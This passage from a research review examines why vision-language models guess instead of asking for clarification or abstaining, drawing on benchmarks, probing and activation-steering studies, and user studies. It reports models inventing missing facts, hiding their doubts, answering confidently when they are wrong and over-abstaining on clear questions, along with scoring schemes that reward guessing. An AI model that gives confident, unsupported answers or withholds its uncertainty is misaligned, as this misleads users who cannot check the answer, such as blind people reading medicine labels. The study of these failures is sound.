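Models most easily ignore weak instructions, such as those that only allow them to abstain. Most of the models that Lan and colleagues tested ignored the "unknown" option even when given no photo, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never abstained when allowed to. The effect of permission to ask is less predictable. It barely affected o3 but made InternVL2.5-8B ask almost every time.

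Hints about asking for a better view and checks by a second model both led to more requests for help or abstentions, including many in cases where the model should have answered. An instruction to ask every time is too broad by design, though it could suit a form or booking system that always needs one more detail.

Conditional instructions are the most promising of the four, but their value depends largely on how often the model asks for clarification when the question is clear. Suppose 37 of every 1,000 questions are ambiguous, which is about the rate Chen and colleagues found for referential ambiguity in older collections. A model that always asks for clarification would ask 37 useful clarifying questions and 963 needless ones. A model that asks for clarification on roughly 44% of the ambiguous questions and, as an illustrative figure, 5% of the clear ones would ask about 16 useful clarifying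 questions and 48 needless ones. Measuring the real rate for clear questions would require giving the same models each of the four instructions on a realistic mix of clear and ambiguous questions, which no study appears to have done.

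## Why models answer instead of asking

Models often ask more questions about the same photo when told to ask, so at least some of the time they could have asked without being told and didn't. There are four main explanations, illustrated here with the photo of three pill bottles and the question "What is the medicine?"

| Explanation | What happens with the pill bottles | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
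| Not noticing | The model reads one label and never registers that the question fits the others | An instruction to ask about ambiguous questions won't help it pick them out |
| Noticing but not saying | It registers all three bottles but names one drug | Its reasoning or activations reveal the problem, and an instruction makes it hold back on the right questions |
| Assumed agreement | It takes for granted that the user means the bottle it picked | It overestimates how often two people mean the same thing |
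| Rewarded guessing | Training gave more credit for naming a drug than for asking | Changing the reward changes how often it asks |

These explanations can be true together. For example, a model might register three bottles but mention only one because its training rewarded definite answers.

### Physics videos with an unknowable outcome

*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) contains 1,404 pairs of videos and questions built with a physics simulator. One half of each pair has a definite answer, and a single change makes the other half unanswerable.

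In 202 pairs, the change is a wall that hides the outcome, such as where a rolling ball ends up. In 500 pairs, the video of a chaotic process, such as tumbling dice, stops before the outcome is settled. The other 702 pairs use the same video twice and change the question, for instance by asking about a ball of a colour that doesn't exist.

The researchers tested 16 models. The standard prompt described the model as part of a robot, stressed accuracy and efficiency, and called for a final answer. A second version added an instruction to reply "I don't know" instead of guessing when the evidence was insufficient. These are the results for seven of the models:

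| Model | Abstained on unanswerable items (%): standard | With instruction | Abstained on answerable items (%): standard | With instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30 | 83 | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49 | 78 | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 10 | 57 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 3 | 34 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 38 | 66 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28 | 39 | 1.1 | 8.9 |
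| Gemma 4 E4B | 43 | 76 | 2.8 | 25.6 |

With the instruction, the larger models abstained much more often on the unanswerable items but only slightly more often on the answerable ones, where their accuracy hardly changed. This suggests they could tell the two kinds apart, because general caution would have made them abstain equally often on both. Gemma, however, became more cautious in general and declined about a quarter of the answerable questions.

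Pramono and colleagues combine these figures into one score:

score = accuracy × max(0, U − A)

Here accuracy is the share of answerable items the model gets right, U is the share of unanswerable items on which it abstains, and A is the share of answerable items on which it abstains. A model that always or never abstains scores 0. Averaged over the four sets of items, the best score was 0.292 with the standard prompt and 0.568 with the instruction.

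Pramono and colleagues conclude that models detect impossible wording more readily than missing visual evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, abstained on 58% of the impossible questions about complete chaotic videos, but on about 10% of the questions about versions that stopped early.

The comparison is somewhat uneven because a false premise is an obvious mistake, while a video that stops early looks normal until it ends, and three legible pill bottles look normal too. A model that is good at rejecting absurd questions may therefore still miss ordinary ambiguity.

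### Doubts that don't reach the answer

On RUMS, the test of flawed requests, GPT-4o's reasoning mentioned flaws more often than its answers did.

Pramono and colleagues looked for the same gap in about 100 failures from each of six models. In the models that wrote out their reasoning, only 17% to 24% of the failures included a doubt that the answer left out. In 87% to 99% of all the failures, the model described an event that the video didn't show, as if it had seen it.

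Reasoning increased abstention in one model family and reduced it in another. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 49% of the unanswerable items with reasoning on and 34% with it off. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-235B abstained on 29%, compared with 38% for the ordinary version, although expressions of doubt appeared more often in its reasoning than in that of the other models examined.

**Hidden details.** *Look Light, Think Heavy* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covered crucial details in images with mosaics and examined how models reasoned about the images. The models reflected more on the image and their own reasoning, but their ability to abstain remained "limited". In the paper's main example of success, OpenAI's o3 noticed the covered area, zoomed in, and declined to answer because the detail was missing.

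The increase in reflection is weaker evidence than it sounds that the models noticed something was missing. GPT-4.1 labelled the reasoning, and its instructions counted a tentative description of an object as reflection on the image, so a model could get that label without noticing any gap. Many of the models were also early reasoning models, such as QVQ-72B-Preview, which newer ones have since replaced.

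Jin and colleagues also found that models reflected on the image less as their reasoning went on, and reflected on the argument most around the middle. In four models, attention weights shifted from the image to the model's own text, so the image contributed less to each new token and the text contributed more. This shift could explain why a model detects a covered label at the start but later fails to account for it. The study didn't test whether restoring attention to the image would lead the model to abstain.

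The clearest examples of a model contradicting its own reasoning come from text-only mathematics. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five open reasoning models problems with missing or ambiguous information. They prompted the models not to add assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem couldn't be solved. The models gave that reply to only 17% to 54% of the unanswerable problems, depending on the model.

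In some failures, the model filled in missing information without saying so. One problem described an appliance sold for three payments of $29.98 plus an unspecified shipping charge, and asked how much a buyer would save. The model invented a charge of $9.99 and presented it as part of the problem. In other failures, the model kept reconsidering the problem until it ran out of space.

Liu and colleagues interrupted the failed attempts at several points and told the models to answer immediately. The models could then abstain correctly in more than half of the attempts that had run out of space. They also abstained correctly at some point in a notable share of the attempts that had ended in an invented answer. When asked why the problem was unanswerable, the models often gave the right reason.

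However, that request tells the model that the problem is unanswerable. The model then only has to find what is missing, which is much easier than noticing unprompted that something is missing. The interruptions also gave the model several chances to abstain. Liu and colleagues found that the models produced "I don't know" less often, and with lower confidence, in failed attempts than in successful ones. "Err knowingly" therefore overstates many of these failures, in which the models seem to have detected only weak signs of a problem and answered anyway.

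### Why a readable signal may not affect the answer

A model's activations can contain information that never appears in the text it generates. Researchers often look for this information with a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations. They train the probe on labelled examples to find weights that separate, for example, answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

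Pramono and colleagues trained probes on Qwen3-VL-8B using one kind of item and tested them on another. They measured how often a probe scored a random unanswerable item higher than a random answerable one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Results ranged from 0.57 to 0.91 across 12 combinations. When they used only the unanswerable items that the model had wrongly answered, along with their answerable partners, the range was 0.51 to 0.88.

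These figures somewhat overstate how well the probes transfer, because each combination's figure comes from the best of the model's 37 layers, chosen after the results were known. Still, some of the transfers are impressive. A probe trained on videos with and without a wall also separated impossible questions from sensible ones about the same chaotic video, with no added wall, so it must have learned something more general than the appearance of a wall.

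A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. In the example of the three pill bottles, the activations almost certainly reflect how many bottles are in the photo. Given enough labelled examples, a probe could learn that three bottles usually make "What is the medicine?" ambiguous. The probe would then connect the number of bottles to the need to ask, but the model itself might never make that connection.

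The text-only probes have a similar problem. Liu and colleagues report that theirs were usually more than 80% accurate by the end of the reasoning. By then, the model may already have written that a number is missing, and the probe could be detecting traces of that sentence. If so, the probe adds little to what a reader could learn from the reasoning itself.

#### Changing the signal

A better test is to change the signal and see whether the reply changes. Pramono and colleagues subtracted the average activations for answerable items from those for unanswerable ones, which gives a direction, v. They scaled v to length 1 and then changed the activations h at one layer while the model wrote its reply:

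h → h + αv

A positive α pushes the activations towards those typical of unanswerable items, and a negative α pushes them away. The researchers used positive values on answerable items and negative values on unanswerable ones. These are the abstention rates before and after the strongest change:

| Model | Prompt | Answerable items, signal added (%) | Unanswerable items, signal subtracted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
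| Qwen3-VL-8B | Standard | 0 → 1 | 10 → 4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | With instruction | 11 → 54 | 67 → 32 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Standard | 3 → 17 | 47 → 40 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | With instruction | 25 → 39 | 78 → 70 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | Standard | 13 → 50 | 41 → 35 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | With instruction | 16 → 50 | 52 → 34 |

When Qwen had the instruction, subtracting the signal roughly halved its abstentions, so the signal probably contributes to the model's normal abstentions. Without the instruction, adding the signal had almost no effect. Pramono and colleagues compare the instruction to opening a gate that lets an existing signal through. Adding the signal to LLaVA worked equally well with or without the instruction, so LLaVA has no such gate.

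The models don't seem to have one general signal for "this can't be known" either. In Qwen, directions from the videos that stopped early raised abstention on other kinds of item only from 11% to 15%, while directions based on hidden outcomes raised it from 11% to 75%.

The internal evidence and the best behavioural evidence also come from different models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 responded selectively to the instruction, but outsiders can't inspect their activations. The internal evidence comes from Qwen3-VL-8B, whose combined score barely improved with the instruction in the main test, from 0.142 to 0.155. The mechanism inside Qwen3-VL-8B may therefore not explain how Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 behave.

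A user also could not have resolved the uncertainty in any of these videos by answering a question. The ambiguity classifier in AmbiSteer handles inputs more like the pill bottles.

### Assuming that the user means the same thing

People in conversation often assume they are talking about the same thing when they aren't. A model could make the same mistake by treating its interpretation of a question as the one the user intended. It would then have no reason to ask, even if it had detected the other bottles.

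The closest test is in *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (Li, Gatt and Poesio, 2026), which uses recordings of pairs of people doing a map task. One person guides the other along a route, but their maps differ slightly and neither can see the other's. In one example, the guide's map has two parked vans and the follower's has one. The guide says "the parked van" and means the upper one, but the follower thinks it's the lower one.

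The researchers gave models a transcript and asked whether the two people currently meant the same landmark. They did this for 13,077 expressions, of which 72.1% had a shared meaning. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B:

| Information given with the transcript | Said "same meaning" (%) | Correct when the meaning was shared (%) | Correct when it wasn't (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No maps | 51.5 | 59.0 | 67.7 |
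| Both maps | 72.7 | 82.2 | 51.8 |
| Guide's map only | 79.1 | 87.9 | 43.6 |
| Follower's map only | 79.4 | 87.2 | 40.8 |
| Written description of the differences | 71.6 | 81.0 | 52.8 |
| Blank images | 18.4 | 22.0 | 91.0 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the model treats a landmark that both people could mean as one they have agreed on. A written description had nearly the same effect as the maps, while blank images had the opposite effect, so the effect seems to come from the maps' content. With maps, the model was also more confident in its wrong answers about expressions whose meaning wasn't shared.

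The maps did improve the model's judgement. Without them, it said "same meaning" 26.7 percentage points more often when that was true than when it was false. With both maps, the gap was 34.0 points. Its overall rate of "same meaning" answers also rose to almost exactly the true rate of 72.1%, so part of the shift may have corrected a tendency to give that answer too rarely, rather than introduced a new bias.

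The results with a single map are more worrying, because a VLM talking to a user usually has only one view of the scene. In 239 cases, the two people had settled on different landmarks. Qwen3-VL-8B recognised 47.3% of these mismatches without a map, but only 25.5% with the follower's map.

Maps also raised the rate of "same meaning" answers for Qwen3-VL-2B and two Gemma models, but lowered it for Qwen3-VL-4B, from 36.8% to 22.5%. In every case, the model was judging a conversation between two other people, so it had no user to help and no chance to ask what someone meant.

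The study makes assumed agreement a reasonable hypothesis, but it doesn't show that a VLM names one drug because it assumes the user means that bottle. Models' preference for large, central objects fits the hypothesis, but a model that detects the ambiguity and guesses the most likely object would show the same preference.

### How grading rewards a guess

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this teaches models to guess, just as an exam with no penalty for wrong answers teaches students to fill in every blank.

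If the model's best guess is right with probability p, guessing earns p points on average, while saying "I don't know" or asking a question earns 0. Guessing therefore scores better whenever p is above zero. For example, if the user is equally likely to mean any of three pill bottles, naming one earns a third of a point on average, and asking "Which bottle?" earns 0.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Kalai and colleagues suggest choosing a confidence threshold t, stating it in the prompt, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each error. An answer is then worth, on average,

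p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t, so the model should answer only if its confidence is above the threshold. At t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, and at t = 0.9 it is 9 points. (For t = 0.75, the paper gives a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) At t = 0.5, guessing among the three bottles has an expected score of 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, so the model does better by not guessing.

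This is the earlier rule for asking or answering with c, the amount subtracted for asking, set to 1, which cancels out what the user gains from the reply. The penalty therefore discourages guessing without encouraging the model to ask. "Which bottle?" and "I don't know" both earn 0, even though only the question helps the user get an answer. To reward asking, the test would have to supply a reply and grade what the model does next.

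Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its scoring guide suggests that "I don't know" may score below an answer with made-up details.

Their theory of hallucination doesn't cover ambiguity directly. It defines errors using only the prompt and the reply. In their example, a user asks about phones but means landlines. If the model answers about mobile phones, the text alone doesn't show that the answer was wrong. The scoring argument still applies when a benchmark counts only one reading as correct without stating which, because p then includes the chance that the model picks that reading.

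#### A good reason to forbid "I don't know"

Test designers can have sound reasons for making models guess. For *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction* (2025), Zhang, Feng and colleagues photographed a man looking at one of several objects on a table and asked models which object he was looking at. Each of the 16 prompts in the main study included an instruction to make a best guess if the model didn't know.

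Without such an instruction, many models refused to choose most of the time. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model could then score well by answering only the easiest questions. Forcing a choice made sense because each photo had a right answer and they wanted to measure how well models follow a person's gaze. In their pilot tests, doing so made no significant difference to performance.

The refusals also show that VLMs aren't always biased toward answering. But scores like these don't measure whether a model holds back when it should, so a developer who used them to choose between versions of a model might pick the one that guesses better. If developers rely on many such tests, this could strongly favor models that guess, even if each test is well designed.

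#### Differences between current models

Guessing probably isn't an unavoidable result of how language models work, because current models guess at different rates. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, looks at the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of responding that it didn't know. The firm's published rates differ widely between models.

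Training choices probably account for much of that range, although the figures can't show which ones. The test also uses only text and asks for facts, and admitting ignorance of a fact is different from noticing that a question has several answers. A model that never invents a drug's name could still read one of three bottle labels correctly and give that name without asking which bottle the user meant, because it knows what that bottle contains.

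### Changing the reward: HumblePRM

Some experiments have changed the reward directly. Tong and colleagues' text-only model got worse at handling missing premises after training that rewarded only correct final answers. When De Min and colleagues rewarded a small VLM as much for a suggestion as for an answer, it made suggestions almost endlessly.

Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026), in *HumblePRM*, tested a finer change. They kept the training examples the same and varied which parts of a response the reward model, a second model that scores responses during training, had learned to grade. Each response had three steps:

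1. **Perception:** describe what the image shows.
2. **Calibration:** judge whether that is enough to reach a conclusion.
3. **Response:** help, refuse or abstain.

In one example, the perception step correctly records that some capsules have no label, but the calibration step classifies the scene as safe, and the response treats the capsules as vitamins. A process reward model, which grades each step, can reward the description and penalize the conclusion drawn from it. An outcome reward model grades only the response, so it can't distinguish this mistake from a misread image.

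Reddy and colleagues trained one reward model of each kind on 3,000 example responses, half of them about ambiguous images. Both reward models started from the same small model, Qwen 3.5 0.8B. They then used each one to train a larger model, Qwen 3.5 2B, by reinforcement learning, with four responses per prompt. They repeated the process with Gemma 4 E4B.

The main test used 931 image-and-question pairs that three frontier models had all judged ambiguous. GPT-5.4 counted a response as correct only if it declined because the image was ambiguous. One question asked for investment advice about a product supposedly shown in the image, which contained only plain cardboard boxes. A response would pass if it declined because the boxes had no label, but not if it declined because financial advice needs a licence. A separate test of 1,200 questions used clear images.

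| Model | Reward | Correct on clear images (%) | Abstained because of ambiguity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | Before training | 47.42 | 48.66 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | Outcome only | 54.67 | 48.34 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | Each step | 54.08 | 61.55 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Before training | 60.08 | 58.97 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Outcome only | 62.58 | 55.42 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Each step | 63.17 | 63.59 |

Both rewards improved results on clear images by similar amounts, but only the reward that graded each step increased abstention on ambiguous ones. For Gemma, the gain over the untrained model was just 4.6 points. Reddy and colleagues didn't repeat the training with different random seeds, so some of that gain could be due to chance.

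They also checked whether the models had started abstaining too often. For this they used the clear, safe images from the other test and had GPT-5.4 score the responses again with a different set of categories:

| Model | Reward | Abstained on ambiguous images (%) | Abstained on clear, safe images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | Before training | 21.8 | 0.26 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | Outcome only | 72.5 | 11.7 |
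| Qwen 3.5 2B | Each step | 91.1 | 4.84 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Before training | 12.1 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Outcome only | 28.5 | 1.25 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Each step | 38.8 | 1.76 |

Grading each step, rather than only the outcome, led Qwen to abstain more often on ambiguous images and less often on clear ones. It led Gemma to abstain more often on both, but the increase on clear images was only half a point.

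The two scorings give different results for the outcome reward, which left Qwen's abstention rate almost unchanged in the first table but more than tripled it in the second. Even before training, Qwen abstained in 48.66% of cases by the first scoring and 21.8% by the second. The second scoring had a separate category for refusals with other causes and seems to have left these out of the percentages. That can't explain the whole difference, because leaving responses out of the total could only raise the abstention rate, and Qwen's was lower by the second scoring.

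Grading each step worked better on ambiguous images for both models and under both scorings, so that ranking is fairly secure. The size of the advantage is much less certain, because no human checked the ambiguity labels or the judge's decisions, and GPT-5.4 had also helped choose the ambiguous images.

#### What the comparison leaves untested

Reddy and colleagues say that standard training tends to reward confident answers, and they present their outcome reward as standard training. But that reward also gave credit for abstaining. In one training example, a user asks how to handle a timer with exposed wires that might be a bomb or a hobby project. The response declines to answer because the device is unclear, and the outcome label marks it as correct.

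Both versions of the model therefore learned from a reward that favoured abstaining on ambiguous images. The experiment shows that grading the judgement separately from the final response helps. It didn't test training that rewards accurate answers but not abstaining, which is the situation Kalai and colleagues describe.

Some of the advantage could also come from having more feedback, whatever the extra grades measure, rather than from better judgement about evidence. This kind of reinforcement learning compares the four responses to a prompt, and if all four get the same score, the model learns nothing from them. Ties are less likely with three grades per response than with one. Training a version with grades for three unrelated features of the response would help to test this explanation.

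### How well the evidence supports each explanation

Some failures happen because the model **doesn't notice** the problem with a question. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly whether questions were ambiguous, it was wrong at least 30% of the time. Newer models probably do better, but TRAPSBench suggests they still miss some problems. With the instruction to say "I don't know", GPT-5 at high effort still answered 43% of the unanswerable items, and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 17%.

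Models also sometimes **notice a problem but don't mention it** in their answer. The best evidence is reasoning that states the problem before the model gives a definite answer. It is unclear how common this is. The instruction raised GPT-5's abstention by 47 percentage points and Gemini's by 53, but it may have done so partly by causing the models to check the evidence and notice problems they would otherwise have missed. The increases therefore show that these models can notice such problems, but not how often they do so without the instruction.

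The **rewarded guessing** argument about scoring is sound, and experiments with small models show that rewards can change how often a model holds back from answering. The large differences among leading commercial models make it plausible that rewards affected them too, but their developers don't publish enough about training to confirm it. To test this directly, researchers could train two copies of a VLM on the same images, rewarding one only for correct answers and the other for useful questions as well.

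**Assumed agreement** has the least support. Researchers could test it by showing a model the three bottles and varying only the prompt's description of the user. In one version, the user would be looking at the same photo. In another, the user would be blind and unaware that there was more than one bottle. If the model assumes the user shares its reading, it should ask more often in the second version, where that assumption is implausible.

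## How unsupported answers mislead users

Suppose a blind man photographs three pill bottles and asks, "What is the medicine?" The model replies, "The medicine is amoxicillin, 500 mg." That reply can mislead him in four steps:

1. **He doesn't know the model made a choice.** The reply mentions one medicine, and he can't see the other two bottles.
2. **He takes the reply as evidence that his question was clear.** A person who couldn't tell which bottle he meant would probably have asked, so a fluent answer suggests there is only one.
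3. **He can't correct the choice.** He could easily have said "the one on the left", but he has no way of knowing that the model needed to hear it.
4. **He acts on the answer or passes it on.** He might take a capsule from the wrong bottle, or tell a nurse that he is on amoxicillin. The nurse hears only the name of a drug, without the photo or the question.

Sighted users are in a similar position when the missing fact isn't visible, such as a child's weight or how a program added up some figures.

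An answer can also lose a warning when it is passed on. In *Playing telephone with generative models*, Elavsky and Bearfield (2025) had ChatGPT and Claude describe a chart, asked a fresh session to draw a chart from the description, and repeated the process. The original chart gave losses from wage theft as ">19" because its source gave only a minimum. ChatGPT's version ended up showing 19.1 without the "greater than" sign, so a reader would mistake the minimum for a measured value.

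### Misleading answers and wrong ones

An answer can be right and still mislead. Whether the man gets the right drug name depends on which bottle he meant, but whether he can spot a mismatch depends on the wording of the reply:

| Reply | If he meant the amoxicillin | If he meant the metformin |
|---|---|---|
| "The medicine is amoxicillin." | Right, but he doesn't learn that it was a guess | Wrong, and he can't tell |
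| "There are three bottles. The middle one is amoxicillin." | Right, and he can confirm that he meant the middle one | Not what he needed, but he knows what to ask next |

Even a lucky guess does some harm here, because he will probably ask the same vague question next time.

The worksheet answer of 6 cm² misleads in the same way, even when it happens to be right. An answer that states its assumption can be wrong without misleading anyone. "If she weighs 12 kg, give 6 ml" is the wrong dose for a 15 kg child, but the parent can see that the weight is wrong and correct it.

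### Opposite trends from the same data

Two people in a study of chart-making got answers that were each right under an assumption they didn't know about. In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people with no training in data visualisation to complete three tasks each, using ChatGPT to analyse data about either films or cars.

Two participants got line charts of film budgets and earnings over time. The charts looked almost identical but showed opposite trends, because ChatGPT had averaged each year's figures in one session and added them up in the other. Both methods are legitimate. In a hypothetical film industry that made 100 films at an average of $40 million one year and 300 at an average of $30 million some years later, the average would fall by a quarter while the total would rise from $4 billion to $9 billion. Each participant saw only one chart, so neither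 had any reason to suspect that the other trend existed.

The system in this study produced charts rather than reading photos, so the study shows how an undisclosed choice can mislead people, but not how often VLMs make such choices about images.

Lee and colleagues found that participants rarely tried to verify the data. There were three attempts in 60 sessions, and neither of the two people who got opposite trends made one, although one of them had told the researchers that they didn't trust ChatGPT with complicated graphs. Participants rated their confidence in the results at 3.73 out of 5 on average, and several said they trusted ChatGPT because it followed their instructions. Following instructions is weak evidence of a sound analysis when the instructions leave the important decisions to the system.

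People may believe they check AI output more than they do. In a May 2025 US survey, about 75% of those who answered a question about checking AI output said they did it at least some of the time (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*). This result and the one from the chart-makers could both be accurate, since "some of the time" might mean once a month. The chart-makers also had little at stake, and all were between 18 and 30.

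### Users who can't see the image

Blind users have particular trouble checking a description. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) tested this with 15 blind and low-vision people who regularly used AI to describe images. They chose nine images that were blurry, hard for models to interpret or open to differences of opinion, and asked participants to point out anything unreliable in the descriptions.

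Participants got one description for some images. For others, they got either nine descriptions, three from each of three models, or a combined version that showed where the nine agreed and disagreed.

| What participants received | Claims flagged per image | Flags that were mistaken (%) | Perceived reliability (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One description | 0.53 | 21 | 5.78 |
| List of nine | 2.24 | 17 | 4.76 |
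| Combined version | 2.62 | 11 | 3.93 |

Participants flagged 4.9 times as many claims with the combined version as with one description, and a smaller share of the flags were mistaken, so they weren't just growing suspicious of everything. The 4.9 figure overstates the improvement, though, because nine descriptions contain more errors than one. Participants also knew to look for errors, which people at home usually don't.

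When participants had only one description, over half of their 24 flags were about missing detail, and only 5 were about tentative wording. A definite, detailed answer would give them neither reason to doubt it. For example, "Amoxicillin, 500 mg" sounds more reliable than "a bottle of pills", even if the model arbitrarily picked one of several bottles.

Comparing answers from several models reveals an unstated assumption only if the models make different assumptions. If three models all describe the most central bottle, the man with the pills will hear the same drug name three times and become more confident.

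Elavsky and Bearfield use the term "compelled reliance" for situations where a user has no reasonable alternative to trusting a model. They point out that always distrusting a mostly accurate system leads to worse results than always trusting it. A blind user who accepts the descriptions is therefore acting sensibly but will still sometimes be misled. Their paper is a position paper with demonstrations and no blind participants. In one demonstration, the wage-theft chart misprinted one of its sources, the EPI, as "EPF", and both models changed it to "EPI" without mentioning the change. They happened to be right, but someone who couldn't see the chart would have no way to distinguish this from a model wrongly replacing an unfamiliar name with a familiar one.

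### Failures that draw no complaint

If users don't know that a model has guessed, they won't complain, and developers who look for complaints will miss the problem. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) examines 100,000 text conversations between ChatGPT and members of the public from 2023 and 2024. AI models labelled 62,557 of the conversations as containing some kind of failure. In 79% of these, the user gave no clear sign that anything was wrong.

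Two of the most common patterns match those described here. In a "silent mismatch", the system answers a different question from the one the user meant, but the answer is plausible enough that neither side remarks on it. In a "confidence trap", the system confidently gives a wrong answer and the user accepts it.

A failure can be "invisible" even if the user noticed it. In the most common pattern, the user left abruptly, and some of those users may have left because they saw that the answer was useless. In 63% of the conversations, the user wrote only one message, so there was no later message in which they could have objected. Among longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible, which is still a lot for a developer to miss.

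Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the single messages to four newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. The labellers still marked silent assumptions in 10.0% of Sonnet's replies, down from 15.8% of the original ones. The paper also reports that most of the remaining failures were invisible, but this is weak evidence about users, because no user saw the new replies.

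### Stated confidence on brain scans

A model that doesn't ask for more information could still warn the user by stating its confidence, but this works only if its confidence is lower when it is wrong. *Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian et al., 2026) tested this on brain scans with eight open-weight VLMs. Given one MRI image at a time, each model answered whether the image showed a tumour or other gross abnormality and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. Of the images, 1,206 came from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and 2,682 came from healthy volunteers.

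The researchers then looked for a confidence cut-off above which a clinic could safely accept a model's answers, sending the rest to a doctor. For the patients' images, no cut-off kept the error rate among accepted answers to 5% for any of the eight models, even when the researchers chose it after seeing the results. With a 10% limit, Gemma-4-12B could handle 24.4% of the images, and no other model could handle more than 2.5%.

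Gemma's confidence depended mostly on which answer it gave. Gemma averaged about 97% confidence when it reported an abnormality, whether or not there was one, and about 90% when it reported none. MedGemma-4B, a version of Gemma trained for medicine, averaged 95% confidence but missed more than half of the abnormal images.

The same confident answer can also be much less reliable in another clinic. Let π be the share of images with an abnormality. Gemma-4-12B detected 61.6% of the abnormal images and raised a false alarm on 29.8% of the patients' normal ones, so the share of its positive answers that are wrong is

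(1 − π) × 0.298 / [π × 0.616 + (1 − π) × 0.298]

This is 17% at π = 0.7, roughly the share among the patients' images, and 81% at π = 0.1. A doctor who reads "97% confident" can't tell which situation applies.

Some of the errors may be disputable, because experts had marked the abnormalities using several kinds of scan, while the models saw one image that may not have shown what the experts saw. However, four of the models also failed to meet the 5% limit on a subset with large abnormalities and clearly separate normal images. The study shows that the confidence figures were a poor guide, but no doctors took part, so it doesn't show whether anyone would follow them.

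### Missing facts about the user

Recommending baklava from a photo is fine for most people but dangerous for someone with a nut allergy. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) built 5,181 scenarios of this kind from 584 real images, covering areas such as health, money and caregiving. Each scenario included a profile of the user that the evaluators could see but the model couldn't.

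The eight VLMs, which included GPT-5, answered directly in 86% to 99% of cases. Without the profiles, none scored above 2.6 out of 5 for safety. Every model scored substantially higher with them, so the models could use the information but seldom asked for it. Their answers were also less careful when the image looked cheerful, whatever the tone of the question.

The low scores partly reflect how the researchers measured safety. One of the five ratings behind the score was for tailoring advice to the user, which a model can hardly do without knowing anything about them. The researchers also generated the profiles to make ordinary advice risky, so the scenarios don't show how often such advice would harm a typical user. Asking everyone who photographs a dessert about allergies would annoy many people. A model could instead say "That's baklava, which contains nuts", which would protect most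 people with a nut allergy without requiring a reply.

### Missing camera views

*I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) tested whether models can tell when they need more evidence. One of its four tasks used 55 questions about driving scenes, each recorded by six cameras around a car. Ten VLMs, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, answered using three of the cameras and said whether those views were enough. The prompt named the missing cameras. The models then answered again with all six.

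With two sets of three cameras and ten models, there were 20 combinations, and these are the medians across them:

| Measure | Median (%) |
|---|---|
| Answers that models predicted would change with all six views | 1.8 |
| Answers that did change | 28.7 |
| Changed answers for which the model had said three views were enough | 41.4 |

Javadov and colleagues call the last kind a "silent sufficiency failure". A passenger or safety driver who relied on such a claim would have no reason to look at the other cameras. When a model's answer did indicate that more information was needed, it was usually right. In the median combination, every such answer changed.

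A changed answer isn't always more accurate, but every model was more accurate with the three cameras that included the relevant view than with the other three, by a median of 27.9 percentage points. The task had only 55 questions, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The pattern was stronger in a larger task, where models guessed a film's genres from either its poster or its plot summary. Adding the missing poster or summary changed 70.1% of answers in the median case, and models had flagged only 13.9% of those in advance.

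### What questions and warnings cost

Asking more questions would prevent some of these mistakes, but it takes up users' time and can mislead them in a different way. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use a text assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or planning a trip. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. The researchers had prepared the assistant's replies in advance, and some broke one of the task's requirements.

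| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing the reply (seconds) | 80.7 | 55.0 |
| Correct replies accepted unchanged (%) | 61 | 76 |
| Flawed replies accepted unchanged (%) | 39 | 52 |

The clarifying questions bothered few people, and only 17% agreed that answering them took extra effort. But people who had answered questions accepted more replies, both correct and flawed, than people who hadn't. The gap between acceptance rates for correct and flawed replies was about the same in both groups (22 and 24 points), so the questions made people more accepting without making them worse at telling the two apart.

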